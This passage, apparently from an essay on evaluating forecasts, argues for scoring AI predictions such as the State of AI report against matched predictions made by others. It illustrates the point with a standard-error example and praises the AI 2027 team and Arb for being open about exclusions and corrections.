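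Graders can use matched non-events as the missing baseline. For each of a writer's predictions, the grader looks for predictions on the same subject, with a similar deadline, that other people published at about the same time. Many of the events these people predicted never happened, and they made their predictions without knowing the outcome. This is better than inventing altered versions of a question afterwards, which only partly fixes the problem.

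Suppose a grader did this for the first 59 State of AI predictions, 53% of which came true. If 30% of 59 matched predictions had come true, the 23-point gap would be about 2.5 standard errors, which is good evidence of skill. If 45% had come true, the 8-point gap would be less than one standard error and could easily be luck.

Finally, a grader should publish every statement left out, with the reason, and give the score with and without the disputed ones. The *AI 2027* team named the groups of predictions it removed in August, which at least lets an outsider restore them and recalculate. Arb went further and offered $5 for each spreadsheet cell it changed because of a reader's correction. It also promised to log the criticisms it rejected, so readers could see where its judgments were open to dispute.
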